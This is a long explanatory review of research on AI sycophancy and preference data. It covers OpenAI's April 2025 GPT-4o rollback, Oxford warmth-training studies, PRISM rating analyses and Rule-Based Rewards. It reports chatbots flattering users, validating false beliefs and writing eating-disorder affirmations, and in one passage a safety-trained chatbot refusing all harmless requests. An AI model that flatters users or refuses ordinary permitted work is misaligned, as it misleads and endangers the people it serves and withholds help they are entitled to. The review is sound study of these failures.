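*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines what happens when people ask chatbots about their personal conflicts. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, chatbots endorsed users' actions more often than other people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical, and users could prefer and trust the sycophantic advice. The paper's title also reports that sycophantic AI weakens people's intention to act for the good of others and makes them more dependent on the chatbot.

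Unlike most paid raters, a person in this position is rating advice about their own conduct, so agreement is pleasant. They also know only their side of the quarrel, and the chatbot knows only what they have told it. They may honestly give a high rating to advice that harms them or somebody else. In Coyne's terms, the rating is good evidence of what the user likes but not of whether the advice was right. The Arena's margin of +23.4 on invalid moral claims fits this account, because Arena voters also judge answers to their own questions.

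Ordinary preference data shows a weaker form of the effect. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures social sycophancy, meaning excessive validation of the image users want to have of themselves. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues summarize it, preferred answers were significantly more sycophantic than rejected ones in four datasets, but the differences were small. A small difference across all pairs can again hide a clearer preference for flattery in the pairs where only one answer flatters, so the study doesn't settle how much sycophancy a reward model would learn from this data.

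### How accurate choices can teach agreement

The audits' findings are closer than their conclusions suggest. In Sharma's regression, matching the user's views shifts choices by a few points when other features are equal. Bhattacharjee counted the pairs in Anthropic's data whose answers got different agreeability scores from the grader, and the more agreeable answer won 59% of them. Both effects are modest and come from the same data, and the 59% also includes the effect of anything else that made agreeable answers better. The evidence supports the claim that some preference data reward agreement, including some unwarranted agreement. The broader claim that raters in general want flattery is unsupported, and Community Alignment contradicts it.

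A model could become sycophantic even if raters never rewarded flattery, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out. Suppose every pair has one answer that agrees with the user's claim and one that disputes it. In 80% of the pairs the user is right, and raters choose the agreeing answer 90% of the time. In the other 20% the user is wrong, and raters choose it only 30% of the time. Overall, the agreeing answer wins 78% of the comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones will learn to score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.78/0.22), or about 1.27, even when the claim is false and raters mostly rejected that answer.

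The researchers recommend auditing preference data by whether users' claims are true and reweighting it before training. In this example, giving true and false claims equal weight lowers the reward for agreement to about 0.41, and the reward reaches zero only when false claims carry twice the weight of true ones. At that point the reward model would no longer favor agreement even when the user is right. Reweighting can reduce the bias, but a reward model has to recognize false claims to reward agreement only when the user is right.

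It is still unknown how much of a finished chatbot's sycophancy comes from raters' choices. The direct test would be to train chatbots on data with and without the lean toward agreement, which neither audit did. Sharma and colleagues optimized against a reward model trained partly on Anthropic's comparisons and partly on AI judgments of harmlessness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a model on rubrics in a separate experiment, but trained none on the preference data.

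## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT‑4o became noticeably more sycophantic after OpenAI gave feedback from ChatGPT users a larger role in training. OpenAI began withdrawing the new version three days after completing its release. The company explained the episode briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on May 2.

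### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It expected the change to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. Over the weekend it watched how people used the new version, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the text the model receives before the user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

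OpenAI said the new version not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

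Nobody has published a count of the people affected. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so a serious failure for one in 10,000 would have affected 50,000 people. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, cites a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. It argues that this had been going on for a while and that the update made it much worse, but its author wanted to know "how often this actually happens".

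### The rule OpenAI had already written

The edition of the Model Spec in force during the update was dated April 11, 2025, two weeks before the rollout ended. In a section titled "Don't be sycophantic", OpenAI wrote that the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". On objective questions, the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question or which side the user takes. When users ask for criticism of their work, the assistant should be a firm sounding board and not "a sponge that doles out praise". It also shouldn't tell white lies, even to make someone feel better.

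In one of the section's worked examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about a late-night fast-food meal in a hotel room. The compliant answer praises the poem's specific details, suggests adding a sensory one, and mentions that the poem doesn't follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. An answer that only praises the poem counts as a violation.

Vague wording is therefore unlikely to have caused the problem. The rule wasn't obscure either. The Decoder reported in a headline about the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), that edition also required the assistant to give critical feedback when appropriate and to be "warm, empathetic, and helpful" by default. An answer can be both warm and critical, but users can judge its warmth more easily than its criticism.

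### What changed in the reward

When OpenAI updates ChatGPT's model, it first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. When the signals conflict, their weights determine what the model learns.

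The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included better use of user feedback, newer data, and memory, the information ChatGPT stores about a user. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are cruder than the comparisons discussed so far. The user judges a single answer, doesn't have to give a reason, and often hasn't yet acted on the advice. A thumbs-down for code that crashes looks the same as a thumbs-down for a correction the user didn't want to hear. OpenAI considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

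Several changes that each look harmless can add up to a different chatbot. In an invented example, a frank answer earns 0.10 more combined reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.05 toward flattery. The frank answer still leads by 0.05 after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.05 after all three. Under the idealized formula for RLHF with β = 0.1 and an even split before RLHF, the model would give flattering answers 27% of the time before the changes, 38% with one of them and 62% with all three. Testing each change separately can therefore miss the problem.

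OpenAI's own explanation is similar, though much of it is inference. The company added the thumbs signal, had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and launched the update although some of its testers had doubts. It is less sure what caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" is that each change "may have played a part". It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

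Neither post gives the model's sycophancy scores before and after the update, the weights of the signals, or a description of the primary signal. OpenAI also doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the most direct test of that signal's role. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how well models follow their developers' specifications, describes the update's behavior as contrary to OpenAI's specification and notes that the company disclosed little more about how it evaluates behavior. The second post was still much more informative than the first. Willison (2025), who had called the first "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

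### Why the tests favored the update

Before a launch OpenAI ran four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test prompts for math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
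| Expert testing | Conversations between the model and experienced staff | Some testers felt the behavior was "slightly" off |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

The offline evaluations didn't measure sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. In February the company had described a set of test prompts based on the principles in the Model Spec, but it doesn't say whether it ran them on the April update.

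In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to some users and compared their reactions with those of other users. This was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings teaches a model to please users, those ratings will probably favor it in the test too. If the new version won 55 of 100 side-by-side comparisons, for example, the reason could be better advice or more praise, and only a separate measure of sycophancy could show which.

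The expert testers had the best chance of catching the problem. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who have internalized the Model Spec, and it informally calls their sessions "vibe checks". People at the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers didn't explicitly flag it, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their vague unease against good scores and satisfied users, and it chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call."

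The testers' unease is hard to evaluate in hindsight. Staff who test every model probably feel fairly often that something is off, and OpenAI doesn't report how many such warnings came before updates that turned out fine. A company that stopped every launch over a vague complaint might rarely release anything. The complaint would have been much harder to dismiss if a tester had shown that the model praised a bad business plan when the user was proud of it and criticized the same plan when the user was not. Such a comparison would directly test the Model Spec's rule that facts shouldn't depend on the user's stance, and Sharma and colleagues had run similar tests in 2023.

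### What the case shows about guidelines

The incident is poor evidence that raters ignore written guidelines, because the people pressing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons had no guidelines to follow. Their votes, like votes in Chatbot Arena, are evidence of what users like.

In its first post about the update, OpenAI wrote that it teaches models how to apply the principles in the Model Spec "by incorporating user signals" such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But these ratings can teach a model to apply the Spec's rule against flattery only if users dislike flattery, and the rule exists because they often don't. The Spec lets a user override this rule by explicitly asking for flattery, but one user's thumbs-up doesn't mean another user has asked for it.

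The case shows that a clear, public rule has little effect if nobody connects it to the reward or the release tests. Hafferty's advice to examine an institution's evaluations applies almost literally here, because OpenAI's Spec prohibited sycophancy while the company's tests measured user satisfaction.

The case is much weaker evidence about raters who are paid to follow guidelines. If OpenAI is right that its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check, and if that signal came from trained raters or from graders with written criteria, then the part of training based on written guidelines was working, and the part without them overwhelmed it. This is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't say where the signal came from. The emergency edit to the system prompt, made to reduce the harm quickly, gave the model a written instruction directly instead of training it on people's choices.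 OpenAI published no measurement of how well the edit worked.

### Warmer models and their errors

OpenAI had wanted to improve ChatGPT's default personality. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a study in *Nature* by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute, tested whether a developer can make a model friendlier without making it less accurate. The researchers retrained five language models to sound warmer and compared the warm versions with the originals on more than 400,000 answers to questions about medical advice, false information and conspiracy theories.

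The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) defines warmth as how far a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions. It reproduces the instructions for rewriting ordinary answers into warm ones. The rewritten answer had to keep all factual details and technical content unchanged, avoid emojis and be not much longer than the original. It also had to express empathy, offer reassurance, validate the user's feelings and use an inclusive "we", as if speaking to a trusted friend. The instructions do not call for agreeing with false claims.

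Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report in the institute's press release that the retrained warm models were nevertheless up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. When asked whether coughing helps during a heart attack, most models call this a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response". Some warm models also cast doubt on the Apollo moon landings.

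The size of the effect is harder to determine from these summaries. The release, as reprinted by Neuroscience News, also states that warm models made 10 to 30 percent more mistakes, which is a different quantity. If a model is wrong on 20% of questions, 30% more mistakes would make it wrong on 26%. Becoming 30% less accurate would leave it right on 56% and wrong on 44%, and a rise of 30 percentage points in its error rate would make it wrong on 50%. The model gets worse in each case, but a developer would respond quite differently to an error rate of 26% than to one of 50%.

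The study is useful for interpreting the April update, though it doesn't reproduce it, because its models learned warmth from rewritten answers rather than users' votes. Training changes the whole model, so training for a warmer tone can also affect factual accuracy, as it did here. Lamparth and colleagues found a comparable side effect when they penalized length and got more confident wording. One possible reason for the warmth result is that a model trained to validate feelings also learns to validate the beliefs that come with them. If someone writes that they are frightened because the moon landings were faked, an accurate reply has to correct that belief at some point, even if doing so makes the reply less comforting.

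### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence against the model is only qualitative. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users opt in to early testing. Outsiders can't easily check the first promise, because a blocked launch may leave no public trace.

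The Spec changed less. In the October 27, 2025 edition, OpenAI kept the wording of the sycophancy rule and added a sentence about respectfully disagreeing with users and challenging their thinking. It also added a stricter rule against encouraging delusions or mania, which neither users nor developers can override. Under this rule, the assistant should affirm a person's feelings without affirming ungrounded beliefs. For example, if a user writes that newscasters can read their thoughts, a good answer acknowledges that the link feels real and asks whether the broadcast ever failed to match their thoughts. The warm models in the Oxford study often failed to separate feelings from beliefs in this way.

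When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, the reactions showed that many users had liked the older model's manner. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* quotes one who missed its "depth, emotional resonance" and another who thought that users of OpenAI's Reddit forum were having a crisis over what they wanted GPT-5 to be. People who post on such forums are not typical users, and someone who misses a model's emotional range doesn't necessarily miss being flattered. Still, their objections suggest that users' votes would have continued to favor some of what OpenAI was trying to remove. Koyejo, one of the experts consulted by Fortune (2025) after the rollback, compared a truly helpful AI to a good friend who respectfully tells you when you're wrong, but users may give an AI like that fewer thumbs-up at the time.

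In its first post, OpenAI had proposed a different response to diverging tastes, which was to let users choose among several default personalities. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's later account of the Spec, states that tone and style can adapt to hints from the user, but truthfulness and objectivity should change only on an explicit instruction. Under this rule, choosing a friendlier personality should affect only the manner of the answers. Whether it does in practice depends on how OpenAI produces the personality, and the Oxford results give reason to test each personality's accuracy separately.

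In the 2026 post, OpenAI also says that when training accidentally teaches a model something inconsistent with the Spec, it treats this as "a serious bug" and adjusts either the behavior or the Spec. Changing the Spec is reasonable when users reveal that a rule was badly written, but it also means that OpenAI could end up rewriting a rule to fit a popular model behavior.

With the post, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. Newer models complied more often, and OpenAI considers most of the improvement real, though a small part comes from judging older models by newer rules. The published chart gives results by section, and the sycophancy rule shares its section with rules on lying, political neutrality and uncertainty. The section's score can therefore rise even if compliance with the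 sycophancy rule falls. OpenAI says it assesses sycophancy separately with more targeted tests, and those results are better for comparing sycophancy across updates.

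## What PRISM participants said they wanted and what they rated highly

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people what they wanted from a chatbot and then had them rate real answers. They deliberately gave raters no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Each participant supplied both the written standard and the ratings, unlike in the GPT-4o episode, where OpenAI wrote the rule and its users voted.

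### From the survey to the ratings

The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, who took part in late 2023. Each first rated how important it was that a chatbot be factual, safe, creative and so on, using sliders that ran from 0 to 100 but didn't show the numbers. Helpfulness and factuality averaged about 90, and safety about 80. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54, with wide disagreement. Participants also wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary chatbot how to behave.

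Most participants then held six conversations, two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. After each conversation, participants judged their top-rated answer on the qualities from the survey and how much each quality had influenced their choice. To limit the influence of length, the researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer.

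Kirk and colleagues found only a weak link between the priorities participants stated in the survey and the reasons they gave later. They suspected that the conversation, the models or the design of the task might explain this.

### What went with a higher rating

Chen and colleagues examined this link in 29,347 first answers rated by 1,396 of the participants. They used computer programs to measure 12 features of each answer. Seven were meant to stand for qualities in the survey, such as safety, and five were features the survey had left out, such as length. They then fitted this formula:

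rating = c + m + p + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂ + error

Here c is a constant for the conversation, m is a constant for the model that wrote the answer, and p is a constant for the answer's position on the screen. Each x is a feature, and each w is its weight. Because every conversation has its own constant, the weights come only from comparing answers that the same person rated for the same prompt. The table gives some of the weights in rating points per standard deviation of the feature, which measures how much the feature typically varies among answers to the same prompt.

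| Feature of the answer | Quality in the survey it was meant to match | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | none | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | helpful and relevant | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | none | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | none | +1.93 |
| Coherence | well written and coherent | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | safe | +0.05 |

Length had the largest weight. In a typical conversation, the best and worst ratings were 52 points apart, and one standard deviation of length was associated with a rating difference of about a tenth of that gap. The 12 features, the model and the screen position together explained only about 26% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and the model and position alone explained 19.5%.

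The safety measure is a weak test of whether participants rewarded the safety they said they wanted. It only counted phrases such as "seek professional advice", and participants didn't perceive answers with more of these phrases as safer. The factuality measure counted numbers and capitalized words, so a wrong date raised an answer's factuality score as much as a right one. Participants tended to see longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, so a person who rates a longer answer higher may believe they are rewarding facts.

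### Two ways to measure the same priority

If stated priorities guide ratings, a person who cares especially about factuality should give it more weight than others do. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting each weight vary with the person's priorities:

w = a + b × S

S is how important the person rated the quality compared with the other qualities, and b is the extra weight that goes with a higher priority. S is relative because many people rated nearly everything as important. With the text measures, b averaged 0.09 rating points across the seven qualities, with a standard error of 0.08, so it could easily be zero.

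The researchers then replaced the text measures with averages of how factual, safe or creative other participants had found each of the 21 models. Now b averaged 0.93. When they entered both kinds of measure in one formula, the average was 0.85 for the perceived qualities and 0.00 for the text measures. People who put a high priority on factuality did give higher ratings to models that others perceived as factual.

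The match between priorities and ratings could arise if a few models were better at everything. The seven perceived qualities had an average correlation of 0.92 across models. When the researchers removed what the qualities had in common, b fell to 0.29 but remained clearly above zero. When they paired each priority with the wrong quality, such as safety with creativity, b averaged −0.06. The match is therefore specific to the quality named, though modest in size.

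This finding also matters for auditing raters against labeling guidelines. If a guideline asks for safe answers and the auditor counts caution phrases, raters can appear to ignore the guideline while rewarding answers they perceive as safe. An auditor could also wrongly conclude that raters are following a guideline, because raters may perceive an answer as factual when it isn't, and the averages can't reveal errors that most people miss.

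### Asking for shorter answers

The survey had no question about length, but participants could write comments after each conversation. A program searched these comments for explicit requests and found that 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones. It missed about four in five requests an independent reader would have counted, so the true shares are probably higher.

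People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight. The estimated weight was 6.16 points lower for someone who asked for shorter answers in all of their other conversations than for someone who never asked for a change. By this estimate, a person who asked in half of them would still reward length, with a weight of about 2.5, compared with 5.6 for someone who never asked. The link also held, though less strongly, when Chen and colleagues used only comments written before each rating. The relative priorities people gave in the survey didn't predict how much weight they gave to length.

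Oddly, a request for shorter answers didn't predict how much length affected the ratings in the same conversation. This may be because people complain when all four answers are too long, and the differences between them then matter less.

People seem to differ in how much they value length. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers, but six conversations per person are too few to identify them. Weights estimated separately from two halves of each person's conversations were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02.

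Personal information helped little in predicting which of two answers a person would rate higher. A general model was correct 65.8% of the time. Adding the person's comments from other conversations raised its accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, whereas replacing the general model with a better one raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

### Correlation within the same prompt

Comparing answers to the same prompt rules out the possibility that longer answers have higher ratings only because generous raters happened to receive them or because easy questions get longer answers. But answers to one prompt still differ in many ways that nobody measured. Suppose someone asks whether to refinance a mortgage. One answer says yes in 35 words, and another says yes in 60 words and mentions the fees. If the second gets a higher rating, the formula may attribute the difference to length, because no feature measures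 whether an answer mentions the fees.

The constant for each model doesn't solve this, since it captures only the model's average quality. In later turns of the conversations, participants rated two answers from the same model, which allows a stricter comparison. The weight on length was then 1.84, smaller than the original 5.56 but still clearly positive. These pairs also tended to be more alike, so the drop doesn't show how much of the original weight was due to something else.

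The median answer was only 57 words long, and extra words can easily add something useful at that length. The preference for longer answers may not hold between 300 and 600 words. To find out whether length itself raises ratings, researchers would have to give people versions of the same answer that differ only in length. The "Flattery, Fluff, and Fog" study came closer to this with its rewritten answers.

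The results on stated priorities have a similar limit, because participants judged an answer's qualities only after picking it as the best and finishing the conversation. Someone who liked an answer for its friendly tone may also have called it factual. Chen and colleagues suggest asking people about both abstract priorities and concrete preferences, then showing them answers in which researchers have varied both.

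### Training on the ratings, two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited 530 of the participants back in September 2025. When participants saw the instructions they had written for a chatbot in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. The edits they made were also small, which is useful evidence because it is easy to agree with one's own words.

The researchers had used the PRISM ratings to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. One learned from all participants' pooled ratings, and the other also learned a short code for each participant. A third model received a written description of the participant in its system prompt, and the fourth was the unchanged generic model. Participants talked to all four without knowing which was which.

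| Model | Share of first answers picked as best | Rating compared with generic model | Average first answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone, with personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 |
| Trained on everyone | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 |
| Generic | 22.0% | | 306 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 |

The model with a written description did worst, largely because its answers were the shortest. When the researchers controlled for length, participants no longer picked it significantly less often than the generic model. Its average rating was 52 when the descriptions contained only details such as age and gender. When they also summarized the person's stated wishes and earlier ratings, the average was 59, about level with the generic model. No version with a description matched the model with the personal code, including those built on a larger Llama model with 70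 billion parameters. The researchers think written descriptions probably work better with the most advanced models, which they didn't test. The personal code added only about 1.5 points beyond what the model had learned from everyone.

Training on the ratings changed the answers in other ways. A language model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The trained models scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool), and 0.46 higher on specificity (giving concrete, tailored answers). Participants gave higher ratings to answers with more of each trait, even after the researchers controlled for length.

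Kirk and colleagues warn of a cycle in which training amplifies traits that people then reward again. Their estimates suggest that specificity contributed more to the higher ratings than sycophancy did. One extra point of specificity was associated with 4.9 more rating points, against 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Given how much training changed each trait, specificity accounts for roughly 2.2 points, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. These are correlations too, and a gain in specificity doesn't make the increase in flattery harmless. Relationship-seeking may not even conflict with what people had asked for, since they often asked for a human manner in the instructions they wrote in 2023.

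### Ratings without a settled opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues question an assumption this comparison has made so far, that a rating expresses a preference. One precedent they draw on is a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were almost unrelated.

For evidence from chatbot ratings, the researchers looked for cases in PRISM where a person had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 and sorted them by likely cause:

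- **No real opinion (25 cases).** One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
- **An opinion formed on the spot (14 cases).** One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54. The researchers suggest that it can seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind.
- **A mistake in doing the task (4 cases).** One person gave an answer that merely repeated the prompt a 1 and a 47.
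- **A real but unsettled opinion (1 case).**

They also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

These cases show that some ratings are unreliable, but not how many. The scores disagreed in all 44 cases, so the 57% without a real opinion is a share of the inconsistent ratings, not of all ratings. The classification also depended partly on what the answer was about. The researchers report that every inconsistency on generic content reflected the lack of an opinion, but the category's definition nearly guarantees this result.

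The "Hello" ratings may also differ because PRISM participants rated several answers side by side, so a plain greeting might deserve a 50 next to a warmer one and a 100 next to a garbled one. A person whose scores vary in this way can still rank answers consistently, and most reward models learn from rankings.

PRISM-X shows more clearly how consistent such preferences are. Participants rated all four conversations and ranked them in the same session. The top-rated model was also ranked first in 68.8% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Participants therefore had real preferences, but their ratings and rankings favored different models almost a third of the time.

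Random inconsistency mostly weakens what a reward model learns. Inconsistency that skews ratings in one direction is worse, and Ghafouri and colleagues found some in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the raters judged requests to be about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. It isn't clear that the new verdicts were better, because a person who rates everything as very harmful is also consistent.

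### What a model infers from choices

A model may learn the wrong thing from a person's choices even when those choices are perfectly consistent. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models infer the value behind a series of choices or a surface feature that happens to accompany it.

Suppose a user always picks an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The choices fit two explanations equally well, because the user may care about avoiding harm or may like formal writing. The researchers then split the pairs and asked the model which option the same user would choose:

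- an assistant that avoids harm and writes informally
- an assistant that is fair and writes formally

Choosing the first means following the value, and choosing the second means following the style. The score is the share of test questions on which the model follows the value. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always follows the style scores 0.

The researchers combined 11 values with 20 surface contrasts, such as whether an assistant adapts to the user or always behaves the same way. They set the choices in fields such as healthcare and finance. Crowdworkers correctly identified the values and styles the options were meant to express 98% of the time. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, the newest from April 2025, then received 4, 20 or 40 of a user's choices before each test question.

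The average score was 0.30, and every model scored below 0.5. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Scores were almost the same after 4 examples (0.31) as after 40 (0.30), which makes sense because more examples of the same kind can't separate the two explanations. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. The models did well when told which values the options expressed, so they seem to struggle to work out the value from the examples.

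A low score isn't necessarily a mistake, because the examples don't show whether the user cares about harm or formality, and some people do choose by style. The researchers acknowledge this and consider differences between models more useful than the raw score. None of their studies had people do the same task, so we don't know whether a human reader would score above 0.30. The score was about 0.5 for respect for tradition and well below that for most other values.

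Ashkinaze and colleagues describe their test as a worst case, because the value and the style always go together in the examples. In PRISM, longer answers only tended to seem more factual, so many comparisons can help a reward model tell length from factuality. The benchmark tested models that read a few choices in a prompt, not reward models trained on thousands of them, so it is better evidence about personalized assistants that infer a user's wishes from a short history. If someone kept choosing long answers about their medication only because they wanted the full list of side effects, such an assistant could start padding its answers to everything.

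## Replacing raters' overall judgment with written rubrics

The models in the Deep Value Benchmark had to infer what a user cared about from the user's choices, and usually inferred a preference for a surface feature such as formal wording. A developer can avoid this guesswork by writing down what counts as a good answer and having a language model check each answer against that description. Anthropic did this with 16 short principles in its work on Constitutional AI. Many developers now write a separate rubric for each training prompt, especially for subjects such as medical advice where no answer key exists.

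### How a model grader turns a text into a score

Suppose a patient asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. A rubric for this question might give 5 points for warning about bleeding, 3 for suggesting a call to a doctor or pharmacist, and 2 for naming a safer painkiller. The chatbot writes several answers. For each one, the model grader receives the question, the answer and the rubric, and marks every criterion as met or not met. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, compute the reward as

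R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and s is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An answer that warns about bleeding and recommends calling the pharmacist, but names no other painkiller, earns 8 of 10 points, or 0.8. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

In a simpler version, the grader reads the whole rubric and returns one overall rating, for example from 1 to 5. The developer spends less thought on the weights but can no longer see which criterion earned the points.

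Either version bypasses the recorded rater choices that standard RLHF depends on. A rule that the shorter answer should win a tie can be written into the rubric, where the grader sees it every time. The developer still has to choose the criteria and their weights, and the grader still has to decide whether an answer meets the criteria. A mistake in any of these steps directly affects the reward.

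### Small checks added to a reward model

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards combine written rules with an ordinary reward model. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) give several reasons for not relying on human labels alone. Safety labels are expensive and go out of date when a company changes its policy, and raters with incomplete instructions fall back on their own views. In one of the team's experiments, raters ranked answers to people who had mentioned self-harm, and some favored answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to someone in another country.

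The researchers also found that the raters' comparisons didn't capture everything in the instructions. The raters knew the safety policy, had labeled similar prompts for months and had detailed scoring guidelines, yet the first chatbot trained on their labels refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. Only about a third of the harmless requests came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and it scored a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. These safety labels made up only about 1% of the reward model's data. No rater had broken a rule, and better instructions about single answers wouldn't have helped, because the problem was which answers the raters were given to compare.

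To avoid this step, Mu and colleagues split their policy into statements that a grader can answer with yes or no, such as "Response contains a short apology" or "Response contains judgmental language". A grader handles such narrow questions more accurately than a request to rate an answer against a long policy. The researchers take the probability that the grader assigns to "yes" and add it, with a weight, to the score from the reward model:

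total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_N φ_N

Each φ is the grader's probability for one statement, or for a combination of statements that marks an answer as, for example, ideal or unacceptable. The reward model in this formula learned only from raters' judgments of helpfulness on harmless requests.

For example, suppose a user asks for help forging a prescription, and the reward model gives a scolding refusal 1.2 and a polite one 1.0. The rubric gives an apology a weight of 0.5 and judgmental language a weight of −1. The grader assigns the polite refusal a 95% probability of containing an apology and a 5% probability of being judgmental, so the checks add 0.475 − 0.05, for a total of about 1.43. For the scolding refusal, the probabilities are 10% and 90%, so the checks subtract 0.85 and its total falls to 0.35, below that of the polite refusal.

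The researchers didn't set the weights by hand. They had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, such as one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with forbidden content, so they knew the correct order in advance. They then chose the weights that minimize

max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

This loss is zero only when the better answer leads by at least 1. In the example, the loss is 1.2 without the checks and zero with them. Fitting so few weights takes minutes on a laptop. The weights also compensate for the reward model's biases, so a team that replaces the reward model should refit them. According to OpenAI, a new signal in the GPT-4o update apparently weakened an older one, which illustrates the risk of not refitting.

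The researchers still labeled 518 answers themselves and adjusted the grader's instructions to make its verdicts match theirs. On these answers, the largest grader agreed with them about 94% of the time and the smallest about 44%.

Members of the team then compared three finished chatbots without knowing which was which.

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests answered | Combined score |
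|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

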